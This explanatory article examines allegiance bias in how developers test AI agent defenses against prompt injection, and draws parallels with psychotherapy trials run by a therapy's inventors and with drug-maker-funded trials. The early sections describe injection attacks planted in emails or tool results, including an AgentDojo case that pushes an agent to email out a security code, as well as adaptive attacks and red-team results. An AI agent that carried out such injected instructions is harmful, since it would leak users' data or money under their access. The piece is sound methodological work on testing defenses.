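# Allegiance bias in AI agent defenses tested by their own developers

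## How an AI agent defense is tested, and where its developer's choices enter

Allegiance bias is the tendency of a test to favor a treatment or method that the tester believes in or stands to gain from. The term comes from psychotherapy research, where the inventor of a therapy often runs its trials. Similarly, the people who build a defense for an AI agent usually also choose or build the attacks they test it on, and they publish the result as evidence that the defense works. How much that result overstates the defense's effectiveness depends on how the test works and how much of it the developer controls.

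### Agents, attacks and defenses

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search an inbox, open a web page or make a payment. Given a user's request, it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next call until the job is done. The user's request and a stranger's email reach the model in the same stream of text, so the model can mistake instructions in the email for the user's. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this weakness to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so the same solution does not work for agents.

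In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent carries them out with the user's access, for example by forwarding private files or sending money. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intent the attacker defeats, which is the user's in a prompt injection and the model designer's in a jailbreak.

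A defense is any measure meant to stop either one. Some defenses only change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after each tool result so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Some developers train the model on examples of attacks, or add a separate classifier that flags suspicious text before the model reads it. Permission systems work outside the model, using a fixed rule to decide which tool calls may go through, regardless of what the model has read.

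### A test on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for prompt injection that has become standard. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank), each with its own tools and dummy data. Every test case pairs a user task with an injection task. In one workspace pair, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and the attacker wants the agent to email a Facebook security code to an outside address. The attacker's text is in data that one of the agent's tools will return, such as a calendar entry. After the run, ordinary program code checks the simulated mailbox and calendar to see whether the user got a correct answer and whether the security code was sent. *AgentDojo* avoids using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

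Three scores come out of this. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task with an injection present. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal comes about. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, report these scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, under one fixed attack:

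| Setup | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| User's request repeated | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |

The tool filter makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and withholds the rest. The detector stops nearly as many attacks as the filter, but it also stops about half of the agent's ordinary work. (Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a stake of their own here, since these setups were the competition for a defense they were proposing.)

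Even on a shared benchmark, the overall attack success rate depends on the mix of cases. The first version of AgentDojo had 629 cases. Version 1.2.1, used in *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a training-based defense, has 949. All of the added cases are in the workspace setting, which grew from 240 cases to 560, so Slack cases fell from 17% of the total to 11%. In the original experiments, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of Slack cases, well above the average. An unchanged agent could therefore have a lower overall rate on the newer version because Slack cases make up a smaller share of it.

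### Static, adaptive and self-built attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, without reference to the defense being tested. AgentDojo's built-in attacks are static. The strongest of the original set is a message telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's.

An adaptive attack targets a particular defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defenses for image classifiers, define it as an attack built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works. The attacker can also learn by trial. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the adaptive attacks are automated procedures that revise the injection based on what the defended agent does. Adaptive attacks matter because stopping any one known attack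 is easy. A filter that deletes a certain phrase will stop every attack that contains the phrase, but an attacker who knows about the filter will write something else.

Security testers therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century cryptographer, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They let a developer keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Narisetty and colleagues similarly assume that someone attacking an AI agent controls at least one source the agent reads, knows the defense and can try as many times as needed, but does not control the model's weights or the permission layer.

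A self-built attack is one that the defense's developers built, chose or tuned themselves. Whether an attack is self-built is separate from whether it is static or adaptive. If a developer writes an adaptive attack that succeeds, repairs the defense and reruns the same attack, the second run is in effect a static test, because the attack predates the repaired defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ask that the final attack take account of the final defense, and they compare that attack to the test data a model builder holds back until the end.

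Developers have been slow to follow these rules. Nasr and colleagues found that developers mostly reuse fixed collections of known attacks or run generic attack programs on small budgets. They then retested twelve defenses and bypassed all of them. In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues found that most of the headline results for permission systems still came from static benchmarks.

### Four places where a stake can act

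A developer who reports every number truthfully still decides which attacks to run, how much effort to put into them, how to score success, and which results to publish. Each decision can change the result substantially.

A hypothetical defense blocks 99% of the attacks in family A and 20% of those in family B. Its developer tests it on 95 A attacks and 5 B attacks. On average, 0.95 of the A attacks and 4 of the B attacks get through, so the attack success rate is 4.95%. That rate is accurate for this test set, but an attacker who uses only B succeeds 80% of the time. With an even split between the families, the developer would have reported 40.5%. The developer may not have chosen the lopsided mix deliberately. If earlier papers mostly covered family A, a collection of known attacks will consist mostly of A, and the developer will have had A in mind while building the defense.

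The usual remedy is to report the worst case. Carlini (2019) objects to averaging over attacks in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, a review of a toolkit for comparing attacks and defenses on image classifiers. He argues that an average describes an adversary who picks an attack at random, which no real adversary would do. Debenedetti and colleagues offer a stricter count, in which the defense fails a case if any attack in the set succeeds on it. If both families of attack are run on every case in the example above, the attack success rate by this count is at least 80%, whatever the developer's habits. But the count only covers attacks that somebody thought to include.

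The choice of attack can greatly affect how secure a real agent appears. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that had done well on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team (people who attack a system to test it) then wrote new attacks for this model using one set of workspace tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The increase reflects both a better choice of attack and more work, and the two effects can rarely be separated in practice.

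The effort that goes into an attack includes computing, persistence and attention to detail, all of which are easy to underrate. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a standard program for optimizing attack text, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). A developer on a budget will be tempted to stop early. When CAISI's testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, their average success rate on five injection tasks rose from 57% to 80%. Small mistakes can also weaken an attack. In the original AgentDojo experiments, an injection that addressed GPT-4o as "Claude" succeeded in 23.7% of cases, compared with 45.8% for one that named no model.

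Attack code can also contain bugs. The DEEPSEC toolkit gave a success rate of 30.4% for a simple attack on an image classifier; Carlini rewrote the attack, ran it on the same model and got 66%. Anyone can make such a mistake, but developers have more reason to look for one when their defense has failed than when it has scored well. Carlini and colleagues write that after long work on a defense it is easy to assume that it is robust, especially when the standard attacks fail. They ask authors at that point to try as hard as they can to break their own work.

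The developer also chooses how to score the test, including what counts as a successful attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites WASP, a benchmark for web agents, on which injections diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in 16.7%. A developer could report either figure as the attack success rate. The baseline, which is the success rate without the defense, can also be wrong. Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, counts an attack as successful when the agent calls a tool belonging to the attacker, and its setup forced those tools into the agent's selection at every step. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended agent pick its own tools, the rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%. A defense measured against the higher baseline could therefore get credit for removing about 60 percentage points of apparent risk that the injections didn't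 cause.

A defense that breaks the agent can also score well if the test measures only attack success. On a customer-service benchmark, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an injection detector cut attack success to zero but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 51.7% to 6.9%. Grading by a language model can also be unreliable, because Nasr and colleagues found that adversarial text can mislead the grader. They checked their own successful attacks by hand.

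Publication is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because unreported runs leave no trace. Developers have a lot of room to choose what they report. *A Survey on Agentic Security* counted 124 benchmarks and datasets in the literature on threats to agents, and 93 of them appear in only one paper, so a developer can choose among many tests without departing from common practice. The survey also found that 66 of 86 threat papers lead with an attack success rate or a similar measure, and only 19 of those 66 also give a utility score under the same attack. Results also vary by chance. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of the simple attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. A team that ran it a few times and kept one result could truthfully report 26% or 39%.

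### Allegiance, sponsorship and the size of an effect

Researcher allegiance is an investigator's belief in, or stake in, one of the treatments under test. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, class it as a non-financial conflict of interest. They list ways it may act, including the investigator's enthusiasm, poor training of therapists, the selection of therapists who share the allegiance, and null results that stay unpublished. The sponsorship effect is the difference in a product's reported performance when its maker pays for the test. An academic who gives a defense away has allegiance without a sponsor, while a company that pays an outside laboratory to test its product creates sponsorship even if the laboratory's staff have no opinion of it.

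Some psychotherapy researchers think the inventor of a therapy gets better results because the inventor delivers it better, in which case correcting for allegiance would remove a real effect. Similarly, in security, outsiders can implement a defense badly, just as its developers can attack it badly. Carlini found that DEEPSEC had trained one well-known defense on too small a model, and for 20 passes over the data instead of the 83 it needed. A poor result from an independent team is therefore not necessarily correct. An allegiance effect is also not always detectable. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, looked for one in 50 studies of humanistic therapy and found no clear effect.

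The fields that have studied these effects report them in different measures, including risk ratios and odds ratios. A risk ratio divides one proportion by another. If 80 of 100 company-funded trials favor a drug, and 60 of 100 independent ones do, the risk ratio is 80/60, or 1.33. An odds ratio divides one group's odds (successes per failure) by another's. In the same trials, the odds are 80 to 20 (4) and 60 to 40 (1.5), so the odds ratio is 2.67. Both measures equal 1 when there is no difference, but the odds ratio is higher when the outcome is common. A reader who takes it to mean "times as likely" will then overstate the effect. For the two-family defense, 80% against 5% gives a risk ratio of 16 and an odds ratio of 76.

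For outcomes on a scale, researchers use the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread of individual scores. If treated patients end up 4 points better on a depression scale with a standard deviation of 10, the effect is 0.4. Under certain assumptions about the shape of the data, multiplying the effect by about 1.81 gives the logarithm of an odds ratio, so 0.4 corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 2.1. Dragioti and colleagues made this type of conversion to pool their trials. They then compared trials run by a therapy's believers with other trials by dividing one odds ratio by the other. If the odds ratio is 2.6 in the believers' trials and 2.0 in the others, the relative odds ratio is 1.3, close to the 1.31 they found across 30 meta-analyses.

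## Psychotherapy trials run by believers in the treatment

Psychotherapy researchers noticed the influence of a tester's beliefs early, partly because they lack the usual protection against it. In a drug trial, a dummy pill can keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the real drug. A therapist always knows which therapy she is delivering, and usually has an opinion of it. The therapy's inventor may have trained her, may supervise her sessions and may write up the results. (Some inventors also earn money from courses and manuals, which *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* counts as a financial conflict of interest.)

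In 1999 the psychotherapy researcher Lester Luborsky and his colleagues found that researchers' allegiances explained 69% of the variance in outcomes among studies comparing therapies. *Biases in research* (Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, 2016) recounts this finding and notes that Luborsky's team called allegiance a "wild card". The variance here is the spread of results from one comparison to the next, not from patient to patient. On that figure, someone who knew only which therapy the researchers preferred could have made a good guess at which one would do better.

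Allegiance is also common. Dragioti and two colleagues looked for it in 1,198 trials. According to *Researcher allegiance*, a National Elf Service commentary on their study, about 66% of the trials had an author with an allegiance to the therapy, about 12% did not, and the other 22% were unclear. Very few authors disclosed an allegiance.

### Reading allegiance from a paper

Authors seldom declare an allegiance, so reviewers have to infer it from the authors' writing. Dragioti and colleagues had two people read the introduction, methods and reference list of 240 trial papers without looking at the results. A trial scored 5 if an author had developed the therapy and had also trained or supervised the therapists, 4 if an author had only developed it, 1 to 3 for weaker ties and 0 for none. The team reduced these scores to a yes or no for allegiance. The two readers agreed on 216 of the 240 trials.

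In *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013) scored allegiance to each therapy in a trial from 0 to 3 and used the difference between the scores. A therapy automatically got a 3 if one of the trial's authors had invented it. It could also get a 3 if the authors described it in detail, gave a specific reason why it should do better, or cited earlier research in which it had done better.

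Goldberg and Tucker (2020), in *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, scored therapies on seven items. A therapy gains a point if an author developed or advocates it, and further points if its therapists got more training or its patients got more hours. It loses points if its supervisor is not a recognized expert, if the researchers removed ingredients from its manual, or if they forbade its therapists to respond as a reasonable therapist would.

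Dragioti and colleagues recorded who the authors were, while Goldberg and Tucker also recorded how the authors treated each therapy. A high score on Goldberg and Tucker's scale therefore partly reflects an unfair trial, which tends to favor one side whatever its authors believe. All three scales also rely on papers that researchers wrote after seeing their results, when they may have written more warmly about the therapy that won. Goldberg and Tucker cite an older study that also rated allegiance from researchers' earlier publications and found about the same association either way.

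### The average effect

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) that had each estimated the correlation between allegiance and results. The average correlation was 0.262, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Allegiance therefore explained about 7% of the variance in results (0.262 squared), a tenth of Luborsky's figure. The association held across types of treatment, groups of patients and methods of rating allegiance.

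Dragioti and colleagues took 30 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, a collection of systematic reviews of medical treatments. The trials tested a therapy against a waiting list, usual care, a placebo or medication, never against another therapy. The team compared believers' trials with the other trials within each meta-analysis, then averaged the 30 results. A relative odds ratio above 1 means the believers reported a larger benefit.

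| Trials compared | Meta-analyses | Relative odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 1.31 | 1.03–1.66 |
| Author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 6 | 2.39 | 1.15–4.99 |
| Author developed the therapy | 30 | 1.36 | 1.07–1.72 |
| Weaker ties only | 8 | 0.64 | 0.31–1.30 |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | 22 | 1.07 | 0.85–1.34 |
| Supportive therapy or counseling | 3 | 1.44 | 1.01–2.05 |
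| Other therapies | 5 | 2.35 | 1.10–4.99 |
| Delivery of the therapy checked | 9 | 0.99 | 0.62–1.56 |
| Delivery not checked | 28 | 1.54 | 1.01–2.35 |

To see what a relative odds ratio of 1.31 means for patients, suppose 30% of untreated patients recover and independent researchers find an odds ratio of 2.0 for the therapy. About 46% of their treated patients then recover, a benefit of 16 percentage points. Believers would report an odds ratio of 2.62, which corresponds to 53% recovering and a benefit of 23 points. Dragioti and colleagues describe the effect as an inflation of about 30%, which is the increase in the odds ratio. The number of extra recoveries in this example rises by about 40%. If the relative odds ratio were 2.39, believers would report that 67% recovered.

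Trials by believers showed the larger effect in 18 of the 30 meta-analyses, and the difference was statistically significant in four of them. In the other 12, trials without an allegiant author showed the larger effect, significantly so in two. An 18-to-12 split could easily arise by chance, so the case for an effect rests on the size of the differences. The figure of 2.39 comes from only six meta-analyses and has a very wide interval. Still, the ratio is highest for inventors who were also involved in delivering the therapy, and there is no sign of inflation where the ties were weak, as one would expect if having a stake in the treatment matters.

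Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, accounts for most of the meta-analyses and shows almost no allegiance effect. Dragioti and colleagues suggest that CBT researchers have learned to run better trials, and they cite an earlier study in which the allegiance effect in CBT trials shrank over the years. This explanation is a guess, because they found no link between the type of therapy and the quality of the trials.

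The analysis excluded nine more reviews because every trial in them had an allegiant author, so those therapies had no independent results for comparison.

### Handicapped rivals and checks on delivery

Researchers who believe in one therapy can bias a trial without falsifying anything, by giving the comparison therapy a poor chance. Leichsenring and colleagues describe a 2009 trial of cognitive therapy against supportive therapy for borderline personality disorder. The same therapists delivered both. They all held diplomas in cognitive behavioral therapy, and they received three two-day workshops in cognitive therapy but only ten hours of role-play in supportive therapy. The two therapies did not differ on the main outcome. The researchers also ran 39 tests on secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and six favored cognitive therapy. About two of the 39 would be significant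 by chance alone. The paper's conclusion nevertheless emphasized the advantages of cognitive therapy.

In a 2010 trial for adolescents with post-traumatic stress disorder, the CBT therapists had five days of training from a world expert on the disorder. The therapists in the other group had two days of training in psychodynamic therapy, which works on a patient's inner conflicts, and the researchers did not allow them to address the trauma directly. Established psychodynamic treatments for the disorder do address it. (Leichsenring is himself a researcher of psychodynamic therapy, and he and his colleagues acknowledge in a note that they are not free of bias.)

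A weak placebo can also make a treatment look better. Donald Meichenbaum invented self-statement modification, in which patients learn to change what they tell themselves. According to a 1983 meta-analysis that Leichsenring and colleagues cite, Meichenbaum's own studies showed larger effects for the method, and considerably smaller effects for the placebo, than other researchers' studies did. A weak comparison treatment has the same effect in these trials as a weak attack in a test of an AI defense.

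The standard safeguard is to check treatment integrity, the degree to which therapists deliver a therapy as intended. Typically, independent raters watch or listen to recorded sessions and score them against the treatment manual. Leichsenring and colleagues cite a 2007 review of trials in the most influential psychiatric and psychological journals, which found that more than 96% of the trials had poor integrity procedures.

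Dragioti and colleagues found no inflation in trials that checked how the therapy was delivered (0.99) and clear inflation in trials that did not (1.54). The two intervals overlap a good deal, but in a separate analysis of why results varied, checking delivery was the only statistically significant factor (P = 0.042). They take this as a sign that allegiance acts as a bias, but the comparison can't rule out that believers get better results because they deliver their therapy better. In that case, checking would close the gap by improving the outsiders' results.

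Integrity checks also miss the kind of handicap in the trauma trial. Its psychodynamic therapists could pass any check by following their instructions perfectly, because the fault was in the instructions. The checks don't detect a lack of conviction either. Falkenström and colleagues examined 39 trials in which the same therapists delivered more than one therapy. Researchers formally checked adherence to the manual in 27 of them, and only one of those checks found a problem. Falkenström and colleagues doubt that such coarse measures would catch a therapist who follows the protocol without believing in it.

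### Do researchers simply prefer what works?

The main objection to this is that researchers may favor a therapy because it works better, in which case their preference would match their results without any bias. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that a correlation alone can't show which explanation is right. Some rating scales make the problem worse. On the scale that Falkenström and colleagues used, citing good evidence for a therapy's superiority counts as strong allegiance to it.

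Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested the objection in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* by looking only at trials that compared different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which they took to be equally effective. If researchers' preferences merely reflected how well treatments work, those preferences should not predict the results of these trials. In 29 comparisons from 20 studies, allegiance explained 12% of the variance in results, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35.

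This counts against the claim that preference is only a response to the evidence. It is weaker as a measure of bias, because the results of the 29 comparisons differed little and the 12% is a share of that small spread. The test also depends on the therapies being equally effective. If one version is slightly better and researchers have noticed, their preference could still be a response to the evidence. True differences may also play a part in other comparisons, where the treatments may be less evenly matched.

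An earlier study by Munder and others, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Allegiance and results were more strongly associated where the comparison was methodologically poor. Differences in the two therapies' conceptual quality (roughly, whether each was a sound version of a real therapy) accounted for some of the association. This suggests that, at least in trials that compare one therapy with another, the effect is more likely to come from a weak version of the rival therapy than from the inventor's skill.

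Dragioti and colleagues found no such pattern when they sorted trials by quality. Their relative odds ratio was 1.54 in high-quality trials and 0.53 in low-quality ones, and neither was clearly different from 1. But they rated quality by general standards such as randomization, blinding and missing data, and a trial can meet all of those while still comparing a good therapy with a bad one.

### Mindfulness and humanistic therapy

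In 2018, Goldberg, Tucker and several colleagues published a meta-analysis in which mindfulness programs did better than other genuine treatments, except those that professional bodies list as evidence-based. Goldberg and Tucker later rated the researchers' allegiance in the 60 comparisons with genuine treatments, which involved 5,627 patients, to try to explain this pattern.

Overall, mindfulness had an advantage of 0.13 standard deviations. The estimated advantage was −0.05, or practically zero, in trials whose researchers had balanced allegiance or none, and 0.29 larger in trials whose researchers leaned toward mindfulness. Researchers leaned less toward mindfulness when the comparison treatment was evidence-based. Once Goldberg and Tucker took allegiance into account, the type of comparison treatment no longer made a significant difference.

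They then tried to separate the effect of the trial authors' commitment to mindfulness from the effect of unequal training, supervision and hours. Each factor predicted the results on its own, but neither did so reliably when they tested both together. These inequalities may therefore be one way a belief affects an outcome, though 60 comparisons are too few to be sure.

Schünemann and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of humanistic therapy found no clear allegiance effect, which seems to contradict this. Humanistic therapies rely on an empathic relationship and on the patient's own experience. In most of the 50 studies, the researchers had no allegiance to these therapies and often used them as the comparison treatment. At the end of treatment, patients in humanistic therapy had worse symptoms than patients in other therapies, by 0.32 standard deviations in studies where the researchers' allegiance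 was against humanistic therapy and by 0.13 in the remaining studies. The difference between the two groups of studies was not statistically significant. At follow-up, the figures were 0.37 and 0.16, and the difference was just significant.

Schünemann and colleagues made five such comparisons across different outcomes, and in all five the gap was smaller in studies without an allegiance against humanistic therapy. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, one of them based on nine studies, and the team tested so many other factors that a few significant results would be likely by chance. The data are too limited to establish an allegiance effect, but they aren't evidence against one either. Schünemann and colleagues also suggest that the studies they included met relatively high methodological standards, which would reduce the influence of allegiance on the results.

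The estimates are fairly close when expressed in standard deviations. The average of 1.31 from Dragioti and colleagues converts to about 0.15. The gap at the end of treatment in the humanistic studies shrank by 0.18, and the figure for mindfulness was 0.29. In the trials where the same therapists delivered both treatments, Falkenström and colleagues found that each point of allegiance added 0.10, so the full three points would add 0.30. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but genuine therapies seldom differ by much, so a bias of this size can determine which one appears more effective.

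### The reviewers' own allegiance

Researchers who study allegiance can have an allegiance of their own. Munder and colleagues checked for this in their 2013 overview and found that the size of the association depended on whether a meta-analysis's authors believed in allegiance bias. Goldberg and Tucker report that those who believed in it found a larger association.

National Elf Service notes that the allegiance scale used in the survey of 1,198 trials came from Bruce Wampold, a leading proponent of the view that all psychotherapies work through the same common factors and that allegiance explains the apparent differences between them. Dragioti and colleagues also used a scale of Wampold's for their 240 trials, and he was an author of the 2012 study of trauma therapies. His view depends on allegiance effects being real, because otherwise the apparent differences would mean that some therapies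 are better than others.

The true-efficacy objection also applies here, since a reviewer may believe in allegiance bias because she has found it. Dragioti and colleagues and Goldberg and Tucker both rated allegiance without reference to the trials' results, so their beliefs could not easily bias individual scores. But they still chose which trials to include and how to divide up the scale. The average correlation of 0.262 is probably somewhat too high because it includes work by reviewers who believe in allegiance bias.

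### Allegiance-controlled trials

One way to deal with allegiance is to have trials run by researchers who have none. Leichsenring and colleagues mention a well-known 1989 trial of two psychotherapies and medication for depression that was run this way. Researchers without an allegiance can be hard to find, because people who know a therapy well enough to test it have often spent years practicing it.

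An allegiance-controlled trial instead recruits believers on both sides. Proponents of each therapy plan their own arm of the trial and supervise its therapists, so neither side can weaken the other's treatment. Falkenström and colleagues recommend "amicably competitive" teams that are equally experienced and expert in their own methods. In 2016, Leichsenring and colleagues could list only six such trials and called for more.

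*Comparing systemic therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorders* describes the plan for one such trial. Systemic therapy treats a problem as part of the patient's relationships. The researchers planned to use two centers, each known for one of the therapies. Each therapy would have its own trainers, supervisors and therapists, and the two teams would be equally committed to their own methods and put in equal hours. The researchers later asked the therapists to rate their enthusiasm for the therapy they delivered from 1 to 5. *Integrative systemic and family therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports averages of 3.95 for cognitive behavioral therapy and 4.10 for systemic therapy, which are too close to tell apart.

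*Treating prolonged grief disorder with prolonged grief-specific cognitive behavioral therapy* describes the plan for a trial of two treatments in which therapists read an outline of both and choose the one they want to deliver. The trial's lead author trains the therapists who choose the new treatment, and one of the comparison therapy's original authors trains the others.

The design balances allegiance but does not remove it. If enthusiasm improves both teams' results, the comparison between them is fair, but both results may be better than an ordinary clinic would get. Falkenström and colleagues warn that a lead investigator can still recruit a weaker team for the other side. The equivalent design for an AI defense would include a team of attackers with its own reasons to want the defense to fail, and as much time and money as the defense's developers.

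It is still uncertain how much the design reduces the bias. Falkenström and colleagues tried to test whether researchers' allegiance had less influence in trials that tried to control for the therapists' preferences. Only six of their 39 trials had done so, and in all six the researchers showed no preference between the therapies. In the trials without such controls, the average preference was 2.1 points out of 3. The researchers with the strongest allegiances had not used the controls, so Falkenström and colleagues could not measure how the controls would have changed those researchers' results.

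## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Their stake is money, while a therapist's is mostly belief. Unlike therapists, they can run double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which drug. Researchers have compared company-funded trials with others since the mid-1990s. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that made this comparison, covering more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

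Sponsored studies had favorable results about 27% more often than independent ones (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favorable conclusions about 34% more often (risk ratio 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). Conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored studies, so some of the advantage probably comes from how authors write up their findings. These ratios don't measure how well the products worked. Nineteen of the papers reported on the size of the effect, but in ways too different to combine.

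Lundh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the items that reviewers normally check for bias. They found no difference between sponsored and independent studies in how they randomized patients, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies reported satisfactory blinding more often (risk ratio 1.25). A reviewer using the usual checklist would therefore rate them at least as highly as independent studies. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the checklist misses an industry bias. But the same evidence could also mean that the sponsored trials are sound and the products they test are better.

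### Better drugs and weaker comparators

A company that funds trials of its most promising drugs will get better results even without bias, as will a researcher who prefers the therapy that works. But the company also chooses what to compare its drugs with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own products, or with a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can't show that a competitor's drug is better. A simple correlation between funding and results can't separate this bias in the choice of test from a real difference in quality.

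Comparing trials within the same meta-analysis reduces the problem, because they address roughly the same question. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies that did this, covering 2,725 trials. They report ratios of odds ratios, as Dragioti and colleagues did for psychotherapy, but in the opposite direction, so a ratio below 1 means the commercially funded trials showed a larger benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is not clearly different from 1. It was 1.06 in studies of commercial funding as such, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies of whether the funder could have influenced the trial. The inverse of 0.88 is about 1.14, compared with 1.31 for psychotherapists who believed in their treatment.

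Other studies of this type also have mixed results. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled a larger database of 4,936 trials. Their preliminary ratio is 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the data. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no association in cardiovascular trials (1.01), but only 12% of those trials lacked industry funding, so the comparison group was small.

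The effect of commercial funding looks small when similar trials are compared. However, "commercial funding" may include money from the drug's maker and from competitors, who would want the opposite result. Combining the two would hide some of the bias.

### The same two drugs under different funders

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, deals with both problems by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs. Oostrom, an economist, told Drug Discovery News that while reading about antidepressants, she kept finding the same two drugs in papers with different funders and different results.

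Her main example is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993. Over the next decade and a half, Wyeth paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded alone, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials were double-blind and used the same standard outcomes. With so few outside trials, results at least this unfavorable to Effexor in that group would occur by chance about one time in eight, so a larger sample is needed to support the example.

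Oostrom took that sample from two large meta-analyses covering 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. It contains 509 published double-blind trials with 1,215 arms, or groups of patients who get the same treatment. She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed one of the authors, published the data on its website, or appeared in the authors' conflict-of-interest statement or acknowledgments. Just under half of the arms were sponsored.

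The sponsorship effect is a drug's lead over the drug or placebo it was tested against in trials its maker sponsored, minus its lead in other trials. In trials sponsored by the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points, so the sponsorship effect was 14 points. The effect was positive in four of the five drug–placebo comparisons and in 27 of the 37 comparisons between two active drugs.

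Oostrom then pooled all the pairs in a regression that gives each drug in each pair its own baseline, so the estimated effect of sponsorship comes only from cases where the same drug faced the same comparator under different funding. Sponsorship added an average of 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's lead (95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27), which is 49% of the average lead of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage (the average was 24%) and 28 points more likely to be the best drug in their trial (the average was 39%).

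The standard deviation here measures how much results vary between arms, not between patients. The 0.17 therefore can't be compared with the psychotherapy figures, such as the 0.15 from Dragioti and colleagues, but the percentages give some idea of the scale.

| Trials compared | Sponsorship effect | Average lead | Effect as share of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
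| Drug against placebo | 0.27 | 0.49 | 55% |
| Drug against another drug | 0.12 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Pairs with at least one trial free of company funding | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Pairs with company-funded trials only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |
| Antidepressants | 0.22 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Antipsychotics (not significant) | 0.09 | 0.31 | 30% |
| All trials, weighted by number of patients | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |

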